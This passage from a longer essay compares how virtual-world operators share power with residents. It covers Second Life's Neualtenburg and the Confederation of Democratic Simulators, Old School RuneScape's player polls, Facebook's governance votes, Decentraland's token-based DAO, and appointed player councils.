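Many landholders are landlords, and *Virtual World Feudalism*, an article on the Yale Law Journal's website, compares the biggest to feudal lords. These landlords buy whole regions, divide them up, and rent or sell the plots under covenants, which are rules such as a ban on running a business from a virtual home. Residents with a complaint about a neighbour must take it to the landlord, because Linden Lab stays out of local disputes. The confederation is also a landlord, but its tenants elect the people who run it.

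### From the snow to a private region

On 31 August 2004 Haney Linden, another employee, invited residents to propose projects that would preserve the mainland's snowy regions. About 20 people worked on a plan for Neualtenburg, a walled town modelled on Rothenburg in Bavaria, and Ulrika Zugzwang and Kendra Bancroft presented it. The company chose the plan on 13 September, which *Neualtenburg's First Birthday* (Zugzwang, 2005) gives as the town's founding date.

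According to the Second Life Wiki, the group leased about a third of a region called Anzere for four months and could use the whole region's allowance of building blocks. It paid the fees and could not resell the land. During a second lease, citizens elected their first government, which abolished taxes to attract merchants and then tried to raise money from a casino, but neither made the town's finances secure.

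Other residents accused Linden Lab of favouritism, and the company stopped supporting projects of this kind. In *Neualtenburg* (Tardis, 2006), a citizen called Claude Desmoulins explains that the company got the land back because it had agreed to renew the lease once and then end it in May 2005. The town moved to a private region that month. Linden Lab had chosen to support the project and could withdraw that support, so the citizens kept their government only by paying for land elsewhere.

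The move changed the requirements for citizenship. In Anzere, people could become citizens by promising to obey the law and getting recommendations from two citizens, and some gave labour instead of money. On the private region, every citizen had to hold land and pay a monthly fee for it, though a plot could be as small as 16 square metres.

The confederation now has six regions with Germanic, Tuscan, Alpine and Mediterranean themes. It had eleven after merging with a community called Al Andaluz in July 2009, but the merger ended a year later.

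### Who can do what

The Confederation of Democratic Simulators' current *CDS Constitution* divides power among three branches, and nobody may serve in more than one at a time.

| | Representative Assembly | Chancellor | Scientific Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Five | One | Three to seven |
| How they take office | Citizens elect them every six months by ranked ballot | Citizens elect one every six months | The council nominates its own members and the Assembly confirms them |
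| Main powers | Passes laws and amends the constitution | Decides how land is used, spends public money, appoints staff | Interprets the law, runs elections, reviews every ban on a citizen |
| How others can stop them | The Chancellor or the Scientific Council can veto a bill | Four Assembly members can remove the Chancellor | The Assembly can start impeachment proceedings |

Three of the five elected Assembly members can pass an ordinary law. The unelected Scientific Council can send back a law it thinks would harm the community, even if the law is constitutional, and the Assembly then needs a two-thirds majority, or four votes, to pass it. The council therefore needs the support of only two Assembly members to defeat a bill.

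This council has long drawn criticism. When Lardner (2005), in *Case Study of Neualtenburg and RFC*, asked for comments on the town's structure, an outsider called Traxx Hathor said the council looked like an elite whose public service consisted of telling people what to do. Aliasi Stonebender, a council member, answered that elected representatives could remove bad members. Hathor pointed out that the constitution didn't make clear whether the Assembly could reject a nominee, and Stonebender agreed. The current constitution requires the Assembly to confirm each nominee.

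Citizens have some protection against their own government. An official can ban someone without a trial for at most fourteen days, and cannot take away their citizenship or property. The Chancellor may take or swap a citizen's land for public purposes, but must pay compensation and cannot leave anyone without land. Once a month, the Chancellor must answer citizens' questions at an Assembly meeting.

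Each person can have only one citizenship, however many accounts they use. This rule is fairer than EVE Online's but harder to enforce, since residents are mostly anonymous to one another.

### How many citizens?

Neither the guide nor the constitution gives the number of citizens or voters. In June 2006 Bancroft, by then a critic, mocked the government as needlessly complicated for 30 residents. The 2009 merger doubled the population, according to the Second Life Wiki, which gives no figures.

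Judging by its rules, the confederation still seems small. A full government needs at least nine people, because the Assembly has five members, the Scientific Council has at least three and the Chancellor cannot belong to either. In a town of 30, that would be almost a third of the citizens. According to the guide, if there are only as many candidates as seats, the council skips the vote and declares everyone elected. If there are too few, it tries to fill the empty seats later.

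The government has nevertheless kept going. Captions in *Democracy in the Metaverse*, a promotional history by the Confederation of Democratic Simulators, date the seventh Assembly to 2007 and the thirty-ninth to 2023, a rate of two terms a year. WHYY's public radio report *Democracy in the metaverse* includes an interview with an elected head who had won office under the name Tor Karsvalt and thought his real name "more or less irrelevant".

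A citizen's 2008 blog post, *four years of virtual democracy*, argued that most Second Life projects do not survive a change of leadership, but that in a democracy new activists can take over when the old ones tire or move on. This is one of the better arguments for elections in a volunteer community, though it holds only if somebody is willing to stand for office.

### One account holds the land

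Neualtenburg's law made the citizens joint owners of their region, but Linden Lab's software could record only one account as its holder. In 2005 the holder was Rudeen Edo, an alternate account of the treasurer, Sudane Erato. Erato described the role as "a sort of pro-active bank account" for the state.

Lardner (2005), in *RFC*, an earlier draft of the case study, set out how a citizen bought land:

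1. The treasurer's alternate account handed the buyer a deed in the form of a text note, and the buyer signed it by making a copy that nobody could edit.
2. The buyer paid the price and the first month's fee.
3. The buyer created a group to hold the parcel and temporarily made the treasurer an officer of it.
4. The treasurer transferred the parcel to the group and then left it.

A copy of each deed went into a public archive in the town hall. The deed recorded the citizen's rights, but the region's holder could still take the parcel back with the estate tools.

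In the discussion of Lardner's draft, a newcomer called Aaron Lightworker asked whether Erato could reclaim everyone's land or sell the whole region, and what would happen if she vanished. Stonebender replied that Linden Lab knew about the town's status and that if Erato tried to sell it, "there would be a reckoning". Llewelyn, another member of the government, admitted that Lightworker was right on both points. She said the company would transfer a region to a new holder if the citizens wanted, and that they had budgeted for the cost.

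It is unclear how that would have worked if the holder had refused. Linden Lab does not formally recognise residents' governments, so it would have had to decide whether to believe the account holder in its records or a group who claimed to own the account.

The citizens had considered forming a real company to hold the account. Llewelyn explained that this would have let them replace the person operating it, but everyone would have had to reveal their real names, and members outside the United States would have needed a notary at an American embassy. That seemed too much trouble for a bill of $195 a month. Neualtenburg had to rely on trust instead, and Lardner thought the risk acceptable because each citizen could lose only a small investment. Operators of some later worlds have tried to record ownership in tokens that residents hold.

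So far that trust has been justified. The current guide still lists Rudeen as Estate Owner and Erato as the person behind the account. But this shows only that one person was trustworthy, and the confederation still has the problem of what happens when Erato can no longer do the job.

Linden Lab also has power over the holder. The confederation's constitution binds every branch of government to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the community's own laws and Second Life's terms of service "without exception". The preamble does not rank the three. By changing its terms, Linden Lab can change what the government must uphold without a vote by the Assembly.

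Linden Lab can also remove whole regions. SCIFI.radio's *Woodbury Sims and Groups Destroyed, Admins Banned, Foxchase Defiant* describes how it took four regions offline because the group that ran them, Woodbury University, had broken the company's rules. SCIFI.radio was openly pleased, and the group may have deserved it, but an elected government would have been no better able to stop the company from taking its regions offline.

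### The break with Ulrika Zugzwang

In January 2006 Zugzwang announced that she was leaving both Neualtenburg and Second Life. She had also threatened to remove the buildings she considered hers. She did not stay away, and although no longer a citizen, she still led the group that controlled the town's forum on Linden Lab's website. Only that group's leader could appoint or remove moderators.

That spring Erato reposted Zugzwang's farewell message, and Zugzwang deleted the repost, calling it rude and cruel. Stonebender, acting for the Scientific Council, immediately banned her from the region. Llewelyn (2006), in *Report on Scientific Council Hearing Meeting on Potential Abuses of Power*, gives the council's account of what followed. It held two meetings of about four hours each, read a written statement from Zugzwang and decided that:

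- Erato had done nothing illegal, because she had only quoted Zugzwang's own words;
- Zugzwang had abused her position, because only the council had the right to moderate the forum;
- Stonebender had been entitled to act, but a ban from the region was too severe.

The council lifted the ban and barred Zugzwang from becoming a citizen until the term of its head, the Dean, ended. She could still visit, attend events and bring a case in the town's court. The council also accepted Stonebender's resignation.

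The review reduced the penalty, but the council was ruling on the limits of its own authority and the conduct of its own member. It acknowledged that immediate bans rested on custom, not written law. It also noted that town law did not bind non-citizens, yet it punished Zugzwang for violating that law. The penalty, a refusal of citizenship, was easier to justify than the reasoning because any club can refuse to admit an outsider.

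The two founders then left for good. On 2 June, Bancroft (2006) wrote in *PHASE III of The NEUALTENBURG PROJEKT* that the private region had "ended in a coup" and announced a new town, Port Neualtenburg, on her own land. It would have "no voting as such". She would appoint the master craftsmen, meet them once a month and take 10 per cent of shopkeepers' sales.

Residents disagreed about who had left whom. Hand (2006), in *Neualtenburg*, asked other residents for the town's history and got pages of argument. Bancroft replied that she and Zugzwang had meant to build a community that protected artists, and that politicians had weakened the artists' guild and turned the town into a parliamentary game. Stonebender answered that many people had created the town, so Bancroft and Zugzwang could not claim it as theirs. Dianne Mechanique, who had sat in judgment on Zugzwang, thought either side could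 be said to have left the other. Another resident, Phedre Aquitaine, said the quarrel had led to copyright complaints under American law.

The Second Life Wiki sides with those who stayed and accuses Zugzwang of trying to destroy the town by deleting buildings and other people's objects and by spreading misinformation. The Scientific Council found in April that she had never carried out her threat to remove buildings, so if she deleted any, she did so later. On 21 June, Zugzwang posted complaints that included "kangaroo trials", piracy and unpaid work. She blamed infighting "enabled by the democratic process" and advised the founder of another community, Caledon, to keep absolute power so that he could reset his republic if it went wrong.

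The citizens renamed the town Neufreistadt and called their government the Confederation of Democratic Simulators. They replaced the disputed buildings with new ones, and in October they opened a second region. Elections and courts had not settled who owned the walls and houses, because Second Life recorded each object as the property of a resident. The confederation now keeps historic buildings and trees in a separate account called Archie. This protects them from a builder who leaves in anger, but someone still has to control the account.

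Power also shifted after the quarrel. The artists' guild had run the treasury, issued building permits and handled land sales. In August 2006 the Assembly began to transfer most of its powers to a new executive under a Chancellor, and it abolished the guild the following March. Bancroft would have seen this as proof of her complaint, but according to the Second Life Wiki, the reason was that nobody had the power to carry out decisions and the Assembly kept having to meet about trivial matters.

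### Following a law and a budget

The Assembly's most ambitious law was the Judiciary Act. In the summer of 2006 Ashcroft Burnham proposed an independent court with judges appointed for life. At the time, the Scientific Council judged disputes without settled procedures, as Zugzwang's case had shown. Citizens debated the proposal for several months in meetings and on the forum, and in October the Assembly passed it as a constitutional amendment.

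Burnham became Chief Judge, and the court began to assess other candidates. Judges would approve most of their own new colleagues and could overturn laws and ban citizens. An elected panel could review their actions but not change their decisions. The code of procedure ran to more than 100 pages. Many citizens objected to the cost, the complexity and the lack of limits on the judges' power, and a special commission failed to reach consensus. In December and early January the Assembly repealed most of the system and returned judicial power to the Scientific Council.

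The court had lasted about three months, and the Second Life Wiki mentions no case that it decided. I think the repeal was to the Assembly's credit, because it corrected its own mistake without having to ask the operator's permission. LambdaMOO's voters could no longer do that after May 1996.

An ordinary law is easier to trace from passage to enforcement. In 2005 the town's government set a monthly fee for land, and each buyer agreed in the deed to pay it. The treasurer collected the money and published accounts every month. According to Lardner's summary of those accounts, the town took in $1,743 in the eleven months to 30 November 2005 and paid $1,414 of it, or 81 per cent, to Linden Lab for the region. It ended the period with $160 left over, $123 of which came from a founder's gift.

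If a citizen stopped paying, the town could take back their parcel, and they would lose the right to vote. The confederation has few other penalties. It can ban people, refuse them citizenship or fine them, but as the Second Life Wiki points out, a fine works only on someone who wants to stay, since anyone else can leave.

### What Linden Lab has conceded

Residents' best-known victory over Linden Lab came before any of this. In 2003 the company taxed residents on the objects they built. *The Top 20 Controversies and Scandals* describes a revolt by a group called Americana, whose members felt punished for a public building project. They scattered giant tea crates across Second Life, set American landmarks on fire and marched with muskets. Other residents took the company's side. That December, Linden Lab replaced the object tax with a system based on land.

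The official guide to Second Life credits the protesters with winning. The timing is consistent with that, but the change also suited Linden Lab, which went on to collect land fees like the ones that used up most of Neualtenburg's income. The protesters got rid of a tax they hated but did not get a vote on the fees that followed.

In June 2005 Linden Lab held a public meeting about disputes between residents, such as fraud and unpaid work, that its terms of service did not cover. Neva (2005), in *The Metaverse or the Fetaverse?*, reported that one proposal would have let two people who made a deal send their chat log to a Linden Lab employee, who could consult it if they later disagreed. Others wanted a business bureau run jointly by staff and residents. Most attendees preferred the company to run the dispute service, as residents had preferred company rule the year before.

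Towards the end, an employee called Adam Linden said that customer support already dealt with such cases. Neva, a persistent critic of Linden Lab, suspected that staff had settled these questions among themselves beforehand. The company did not want to judge disputes between residents, so it left them to judge one another. *Virtual World Feudalism* later described landlords settling disputes over covenants without Linden Lab's help.

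Residents can still talk to the company regularly about software. modemworld.me's *2026 week #26* (2026) describes an open meeting, generally held twice a month, about Second Life's development. The meeting covers the company's policy on viewers, the programs people use to enter Second Life, some of which residents write themselves. Residents published notes and a video of the meeting on 26 June, so anyone could follow it. But attendees are unelected and speak only for themselves.

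Linden Lab also decides whether land continues to exist. In 2026 it announced that it would close Gaeta 1, part of the mainland, and then cancelled the closure. These events alone do not show whether residents' objections led to the reversal. By September, the company had set aside parcels on another continent for former Gaeta residents who had asked to move because of the planned closure, according to modemworld.me's *Lab provides Zindra new land update for Second Life* (2026).

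## Has any operator bound itself to residents' votes?

Jagex, the British company that runs the online fantasy game Old School RuneScape, has put most new content to a player vote since 2013, adding it only if a large majority votes yes. EVE Online's council cannot block new content, and LambdaMOO's wizards promised to carry out ballot results but withdrew that promise after about three years.

In 2013 players voted for Jagex to create Old School RuneScape, a version of RuneScape based on its earlier days, alongside the current game, according to Player.One's *Old School Runescape*. Jagex promised them that it would make no design changes without their vote. It recalled that promise in *Polling Changes*, an October 2022 announcement explaining why it wanted more freedom.

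### How Jagex runs a poll

Voters must be paying members with at least 25 hours of play and a total skill level of 300. The skill requirement is low, since the largest group of voters in one big poll had totals between 1,800 and 2,100. Each question offers yes, no or skip, and Jagex normally leaves out skips when calculating percentages. Under Jagex's *Polling charter*, a proposal passes with more than 70 per cent voting yes. The pass mark was 75 per cent until 2022.

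Jagex used to publish a nearly complete design before it asked for votes. It admitted in 2022 that this gave players "an illusion of choice", because by then it had often started work and had little room to change anything. Under the procedure it announced that year:

1. Jagex publishes an outline, such as a plan for a new dungeon, and asks players whether they want it.
2. If the outline passes, the developers start building.
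3. Jagex publishes details as they take shape, including the rewards, and collects comments.
4. Players vote on the most important of those details.
5. Jagex finishes the work and releases it.

Jagex later gave its polls clearer labels. In a "greenlight" poll, players vote only on whether the company should explore an idea, while a successful "lock-in" poll commits it to releasing the update. However, *Introducing Poll System Improvements* reserves the company's right to change or cancel the update if development runs into problems, and promises an explanation if that happens.

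Jagex also writes the questions, so players can block a proposal but depend on the company to make one. In 2022 a player complained on Reddit that the developers pitched their own ideas and left everyone else to accept or reject them. JagexAyiza, a member of staff, called this a really good point and answered that the company used its annual survey and players' habits to decide what to offer.

### Warding and Sailing

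In July 2019 Jagex asked players whether to add Warding, a new skill for characters to train. Jagex's *Warding Poll Results* (2019) reports 125,147 votes, the most for any content poll until then. Of these, 82,633 were in favour and 41,726 against, and the remaining 788 voters presumably skipped the question. Excluding them, 66.4 per cent were in favour. Warding needed 93,270 yes votes to reach 75 per cent, so 10,637 people would have had to change sides.

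Jagex did not add the Warding skill, although it had already designed it and almost two thirds of voters wanted it. This is the best evidence that the polls bind the company. The proposal would also have missed the later 70 per cent threshold by 4,419 votes and LambdaMOO's two-to-one threshold by 819.

Warding was the third skill that Jagex had polled, and players had accepted none of them. In December 2022 the company instead began by asking whether players wanted a new skill at all, then developed one called Sailing with the help of surveys, streams and discussions. In the summer of 2023, 161,381 people voted on Sailing. Jagex's *Sailing Poll Results Summary* put support at around 71 or 72 per cent for most of the poll, enough under the new pass mark but not under the old one.

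In that summary, Jagex thanked "the 21,000 of you" who had voted no, but 28 per cent of the voters would be about 45,000 people. If only 21,000 voted no, Sailing might have passed under the old rule too, and either a great many voters skipped the question or the percentage is wrong. The percentage seems more trustworthy, because Jagex published it with graphs of the vote over time.

The veto still did some good after Sailing passed. Only about 62 per cent of players with the highest skill totals supported it, and Jagex said it would invite groups of no voters to explain what should change. By Jagex's count, 26 per cent of those who had opposed any new skill in December voted for Sailing. The Old School RuneScape Wiki (2026) lists fixes to boat combat among that March's updates, so Jagex evidently built what the voters had approved.

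### Should everyone vote on everything?

A high pass mark protects people who like the game as it is, but it makes it hard for a small group to get the changes it wants. Players who enjoy player-versus-player (PvP) combat often saw their proposals fail. In *A Message to our Community* (2019), Jagex acknowledged a running joke that urged people to vote no to every PvP poll. That September, it wrote in *Polling PvP Updates* that it could see how people voted but not whether they did it out of spite.

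Jagex tested a remedy in spring 2022, when it polled players on the rewards for a new PvP arena. For most questions, it accepted votes only from players with at least 20 kills in PvP areas or a win in Last Man Standing, a PvP minigame. Many of the excluded players objected, and some also disliked rewards that seemed to let PvP players skip long tasks elsewhere in the game.

Most of the rewards failed anyway. According to Jagex's *The PvP Arena* (2022), players with no recorded kills, who had probably qualified through the minigame, cast 80 per cent of the no votes. Jagex then recounted the poll, including only players who had killed others. On that count, four items had a realistic chance of passing and the rest would still have failed. The rewards were apparently unpopular with the players they were meant for, so spite cannot explain the whole result.

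Jagex can also hold another vote on a proposal that players rejected. In January 2023, it used *Poll 78* to repeat votes on proposals that had narrowly failed, this time under the lower pass mark. This is fair to people who narrowly lost, but it also means a no vote lasts only until Jagex decides to repeat the question, and players can't call a repeat vote themselves.

### Changing the rules of voting

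In its 2014 *Old School Poll Survey*, Jagex promised that any change to the polls would itself need 75 per cent approval from players. Of the 21,700 people who took part in the survey, about 45 per cent wanted a lower pass mark, 42 per cent wanted to leave it alone and 13 per cent wanted a higher one.

Jagex polled players on lowering the approval threshold from 75 to 70 per cent in 2015, and again in February 2017 along with other changes. In its *Dev Blog* (2017), Jagex said it hoped that hiding the running totals would make people vote on the content rather than on how close a question was to passing, and thought that limiting some questions to the players they affected would help small groups. Jagex's *Old School Polls* shows that none of the changes reached 75 per cent. Jagex later made at least three of them.

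| Proposed change | Yes votes in 2017 | What Jagex did later |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the running totals | 66.7% | Hid them from April 2019 |
| Limit some questions to the players they affect | 66.5% | Limited most of the PvP arena poll in 2022 |
| Lower the pass mark from 75 to 70 per cent | 56.8% | Lowered it in October 2022 |

Jagex first hid vote totals in *Old School Content Poll #67* (2019), which opened less than a month after the company said it wanted to study the whole system before making that change. Player.One reported that hiding the totals was a trial meant to encourage people to vote and discourage them from following the crowd. The limit on the PvP arena poll went further than the 2017 proposal, which covered only changes that affected nobody else.

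Jagex lowered the pass mark by announcement. It cited favourable answers in that year's player survey and ran the first poll under the new system on 2 November 2022, days after publishing its plans (Jagex, *Future Quests & More*, 2022). By the standard it set itself in 2014, Jagex had broken a promise.

Jagex had a case for breaking it. More than half of the voters had supported each of the three changes in 2017, and a rule that needs 75 per cent to alter it lets a quarter of the voters preserve it indefinitely. Jagex also argued that, because fewer than 6 per cent of active members voted, 1.5 per cent of members could block an update under the old pass mark. But the new mark raises that only to about 1.8 per cent, and low turnout also means that an update can now pass with the support of about 4 per cent of members. Low turnout is a better reason to attract more voters than to lower the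 pass mark.

Jagex took away much less than LambdaMOO's wizards did in 1996, because players can still reject a new skill or an expansion. But Jagex kept its promise about the polling system only until it strongly wanted something that voters had refused.

### What Jagex does without a poll

In January 2017 Jagex exempted only temporary content and bug fixes from polls, according to Jagex's *Dev Blog* (2017). Jagex's *Polling Charter* (2022) has eleven headings under what the company won't poll. Some of them, such as small fixes, wrote down what it was already doing. The main exemptions are:

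- the prices of membership and of bonds, items that players can buy for real money and exchange for membership;
- changes to protect the "integrity" and balance of the game;
- changes to the polling system itself;
- the appearance of items, characters and menus;
- separate game modes and seasonal events;
- tutorials for new players, who have not played enough to vote;
- changes for accessibility and diversity.

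The integrity exemption is the broadest. Jagex said that protecting the game sometimes means doing things that "wouldn't get majority support in a poll". Under the exemption, it can weaken an item that is too powerful, close a spot where players were unexpectedly safe from monsters, or change a popular feature that makes much of the game pointless. It promised to keep such changes minimal. The exemption is reasonable in principle, because players who profit from a mistake in the code have a strong reason to vote for keeping it. But Jagex alone decides which changes qualify, so it could in theory call an unpopular redesign a matter of integrity.

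It is unclear how often Jagex has used this power. The company gave one example in the charter, a change to a weapon called the dragon spear. In 2019 it changed the rules of the minigame Last Man Standing without a poll, saying that the minigame's players overwhelmingly liked the changes and nobody else was affected, though it did poll the rewards. Jagex used its power over prices as recently as 10 March 2026, the date the Old School RuneScape Wiki gives for an announcement of new membership and bond prices.

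Players have sometimes influenced the company's finances anyway. In 2019 Jagex polled players on a plan for partnerships with other companies involving cosmetic rewards, and ended the poll early because the response was so negative. In January 2025 it surveyed players about more expensive membership and cheaper tiers with advertising. GamesRadar+'s *Old School RuneScape gets one of 2025's first Steam review bombs* (2025) reported that, after angry protests, the chief executive, Phil Mansell, assured players that the changes would not happen. Players had not voted on these prices, and the pressure came from complaints, bad reviews and the threat of lost subscriptions.

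From 29 October to 11 November 2025, Jagex put some of its income from the current version of RuneScape to a vote. Players could vote to remove Treasure Hunter, which sold chances at prizes for real money, and Jagex committed to removing it if 100,000 votes were cast. Jagex's *The Players Have Spoken!* announced that the purchases would end on 19 January 2026. Such a commitment is unusual among operators, but Jagex had proposed the removal itself, as part of a plan to rebuild the game's reputation for fairness, and was asking players to vote for it.

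### Facebook's 30 per cent rule

Jagex counts the opinions of whoever votes. Facebook also promised to obey its users' votes, but only if more than 30 per cent of them took part. When it held its first vote, on new terms of service, it had about 200 million users, so a binding result needed about 60 million voters. Roughly 0.3 per cent voted, according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, and Facebook's general counsel said the company would lower the threshold. It was still 30 per cent in June 2012, when 342,632 of 900 million members voted, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012).

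Facebook's last vote, in December 2012, was partly on whether to remove the clause that gave users a vote (ABC News, *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook*, 2012). Schrage (2012) reported for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters, or 88 per cent, wanted to keep the existing documents. But Facebook had more than a billion users by then, and the result would have been binding only if some 300 million had voted. The company treated the result as advice and stopped holding votes.

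No vote had come near the threshold, so Facebook's reserved power applied every time. A writer at the Oxford Internet Institute called the June vote a farce and argued that Facebook had designed it to miss the threshold. In December, Schrage in effect replied to such complaints, writing that the company had made substantial efforts to tell people about the vote by e-mail and in their news feeds. Whatever Facebook intended, its managers had known since the first vote how few people would take part. Old School RuneScape's polls would also fail a 30 per cent rule, because fewer than 6 per cent of its members vote.

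### A law that needs a programmer

Players of A Tale in the Desert, a game about building a society in ancient Egypt, can write laws as well as vote on them. The game restarts with each numbered "Tale". A player writes a petition, gathers signatures and puts it to a vote. The developer, Andrew Tepper, known in the game as the Pharaoh, wrote each successful law into the game's code, according to Nightmare Mode's *A Strange Tale in the Cracked-dirt Desert, Part I*.

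A Wiki in the Desert's *Laws* explains that a law in the game can regulate how players act but cannot give them new abilities. A petition is invalid if it asks for something that a real government could not do. The wiki's example is a law that lets people run faster. By that test, players could ban building next to a stranger's camp.

This rule is nearly the opposite of LambdaMOO's vetting, which required petitions to ask for a technical change. It is closer to Morningstar and Farmer's advice to keep a world's physics out of residents' control. It saves the developer from building whatever voters imagine, but it also keeps the most valuable decisions from voters, because much of what players want from a game is new things to do.

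Players can ask for such things separately. According to Desert Nomad, a recent guide to the game, there are three kinds of petition:

| Petition | Signatures needed | Vote needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 15 | More than 50 per cent | Binding within the territory of a player's house |
| Code of conduct | 35 | 66 per cent | Advice that the game does not enforce |
| Feature request | 25 | A vote across all of Egypt | Proposes a new feature |

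A code of conduct needs more support than a law, although nobody has to obey a code. Laws now cover only one house's territory, so each one affects fewer people than when the vote covered everyone. The developers are removing houses in Tale 12, which will change the reach of laws and codes again.

The operator's strongest power in this system was inaction, because a law that passed had no effect until Tepper found time to code it. He did not have to veto a law or announce a new policy, as LambdaMOO's wizards had done. Nightmare Mode's reporter found that Tepper had become inactive and that the whole legislative process had stalled, because nobody else was coding the results of votes. Players complained, and some left. The reporter was unsure whether the stalled laws explained the shrinking population, and people who have left a game are likely to blame its management.

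### Votes by the token in Decentraland

Decentraland's founders tried to stop depending on an operator's goodwill. Decentraland is a three-dimensional world whose currency, MANA, and plots of land, called LAND, are tokens on a blockchain, a public ledger kept jointly by many computers. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger, control what can happen to the tokens. A LAND owner holds the token directly and needs no trusted treasurer like Neualtenburg's.

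The holders make decisions through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote under rules written partly into smart contracts. Decentraland said in its introduction to the DAO that the holders would decide which wearable items to allow, how to moderate content, which outside tokens people could use in the world, and what to do about LAND, including future auctions. The DAO also has its own money.

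According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023), a proposal must pass three votes in turn to become a governing rule. Each vote requires a simple majority and a minimum amount of participating voting power. People get voting power from the MANA, LAND and registered names they own.

This gives a very different result from counting people. Suppose that ten holders of an imaginary world's tokens vote on whether to open a private beach to everyone, and that each token carries one vote:

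| Who votes | Tokens | Choice | Counted by person | Counted by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine residents | 1,000 each | Open it | 9 | 9,000 |
| One investor | 20,000 | Keep it private | 1 | 20,000 |

The residents win by nine to one if each person has one vote, but lose by more than two to one if each token has one vote. They could win the token vote by buying 11,001 more tokens, which would cost about $1,100 at an invented price of ten cents each.

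The minimum turnout gives the investor even more power. If at least 15,000 tokens must take part, the nine residents cannot pass anything without him, even if they all agree. He can meet the minimum alone. How closely Decentraland resembles this example depends on how widely its tokens are held and on who votes.

EVE Online's players can buy extra votes too, but they must keep paying for the accounts, whereas someone who buys tokens to win a vote can sell them afterwards. Token voting is also more like a shareholders' meeting than a residents' assembly, because an investor who never visits Decentraland can vote and someone who spends every evening there but owns none of its tokens cannot.

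### Who can stop a token vote?

When a proposal wins a vote in Decentraland, a small DAO Committee makes the blockchain transactions needed to carry it out. According to Decentraland's documentation, each transaction is automatically delayed by 24 hours, during which the Committee or a Security Advisory Board can revoke it. The Board can also pause or cancel anything the Committee starts. It has five members, all experts in the programming language of the smart contracts, and the development team chose the original members.

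Changes to the LAND contracts need the Board's unanimous support, so any one of its five members can block a change that token holders want. This is a sensible precaution, because a mistake in a smart contract can lose people's property within minutes, and the ledger has no administrator who can restore it. LambdaMOO's wizards guarded their database for a similar reason. But the power to stop dangerous transactions also lets the Board stop ones it dislikes.

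In the proposal *Community Feedback on Security Advisory Board*, DAO member LordLike asked who the Board's members were, how the DAO should choose them and whether they should report on their work. LordLike pointed out that the Board could halt the DAO's operations and held keys to its most important contracts. The Board could therefore overrule the voters. The proposal passed in about 2023.

In a vote that closed in late 2025 or 2026, token holders backed a proposal to remove one of the Board's members. The proposer, Ghost, alleged in *Removal of SAB Member Kyllian Hprivakos Due to Active Legal Dispute* that the member was in a legal dispute over unreturned funds connected with the DAO and had acted against decisions the DAO had approved. The vote did not establish that these claims were true, but it does show that token holders were still using the system and thought they had authority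 over the people who guarded it. They still needed someone with the right keys to carry out the removal. It is unclear how often the Board has cancelled a vote's result.

The DAO now also has a Council. A member called Fehz proposed that the Council vote on major decisions first and that token holders then be able to veto them. This would probably be faster than three rounds of voting, but holders could only block those decisions instead of making them, and they would have to notice each one in time.

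Even a secure LAND token is useful only while the programs that draw Decentraland recognise its owner, and somebody has to maintain those programs. The firmest concession concerns MANA, Decentraland's currency. According to Decentraland's introduction, the private key that controlled the currency's contract was thrown away by its holders. Without it, the developers cannot take back control of the contract the way Jagex took back control of its pass mark, and token holders cannot change the contract either, however large their majority.

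## Do appointed panels and randomly chosen assemblies do better than elected councils?

Elections favour residents who organise, as EVE Online's null sec blocs do, and most people don't vote. An operator can avoid both problems by picking the members itself or by choosing them at random, as courts do with juries. CCP appoints two of its council's twelve members, and other companies have appointed whole panels. In 2022 Meta consulted a random sample of more than 6,000 people about bullying in virtual reality.

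### World of Warcraft's Community Council

Blizzard announced a Community Council for its online fantasy game World of Warcraft in 2021. Players applied through a form that asked about their interests and expertise, and Blizzard chose among them. GameSpot's *Blizzard Creates World Of Warcraft Community Council To Gather Detailed Fan Feedback* quotes the company's examples of interests and expertise, from the hardest group battles to accessibility and collecting outfits. Dot Esports reported that Blizzard would invite at least 100 players. MMOBomb's *Blizzard Announces World Of Warcraft Community Council And You Can Apply!* compared the plan to EVE's council, "only without the voting".

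According to Kotaku Australia, anyone could read the council's forum, but only members and developers could post there. Blizzard also planned private discussions and live chats. It said in *Introducing the World of Warcraft Community Council* that the programme was about current and past experience of the game and would give members no access to unannounced information.

Other players could therefore see much of what members told the company. EVE's voters could not do this when the sixth council moved its business to a private Skype channel. But members could comment on a change only after Blizzard had announced it. By Gianturco's argument, that is too late to save much money, because the company has already paid for the design.

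Members served for one year, after which Blizzard planned to "unflag" them and reopen applications to everyone. In its *WoW Community Council Update* (February 2022), Blizzard announced a large second wave of members and said it would add more whenever a discussion needed other voices. This is an advantage over an election, since a company that notices its panel has no healers or casual players can invite some the same week. It could also add members to outnumber its critics, though nothing suggests that Blizzard did.

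Blizzard's panel, like EVE's council, followed a scandal. Kotaku Australia mentioned criticism of recent design decisions and revelations of abusive behaviour by people associated with the game, and MMOBomb noted that California was investigating Blizzard's parent company over harassment. Blizzard said only that it wanted more detailed feedback.

It is unclear whether the council still exists or whether it ever changed the game. Its influence would be easier to trace than that of EVE's council, because its forum is public and readers could compare members' suggestions with later updates. Even a close match would not prove much, since the developers might already have been planning the change.

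### The Lord of the Rings Online's secret council

Turbine, which then ran The Lord of the Rings Online, had its council members discuss upcoming content with developers but did not let them tell other players about it.

Players applied or nominated someone else, and Turbine could also approach people directly. Engadget reported that applicants for the second council had to be adults who had played for at least six months and could converse in English. Members served for a year under a confidentiality agreement. Ten Ton Hammer reported that they would talk to developers over Skype, and that Turbine wanted 30 to 50 of them. Turbine had chosen more for 2013, when Engadget's *LotRO player council selected* (2013) counted 69 names. It published the names, but its community manager said that members "cannot discuss their actions or activity as a member of the council".

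Other players therefore knew who was supposed to represent their way of playing, but could not find out whether those people represented it well. EVE's delegates also sign a confidentiality agreement, but they can campaign on their record and voters can replace them.

Turbine set up a similar council for its other game, Dungeons and Dragons Online. Engadget's *Dungeons and Dragons Online announces 2014 player council* (2014) reported that it had 30 hand-picked members. They had to keep playing actively, and the rules copied in the DDO wiki's *DDO Players Council* let Turbine decide "at its sole discretion" what counted as active. Members also had to deal with staff constructively and respectfully. This was a reasonable requirement, but it let the company judge whether its critics were being constructive.

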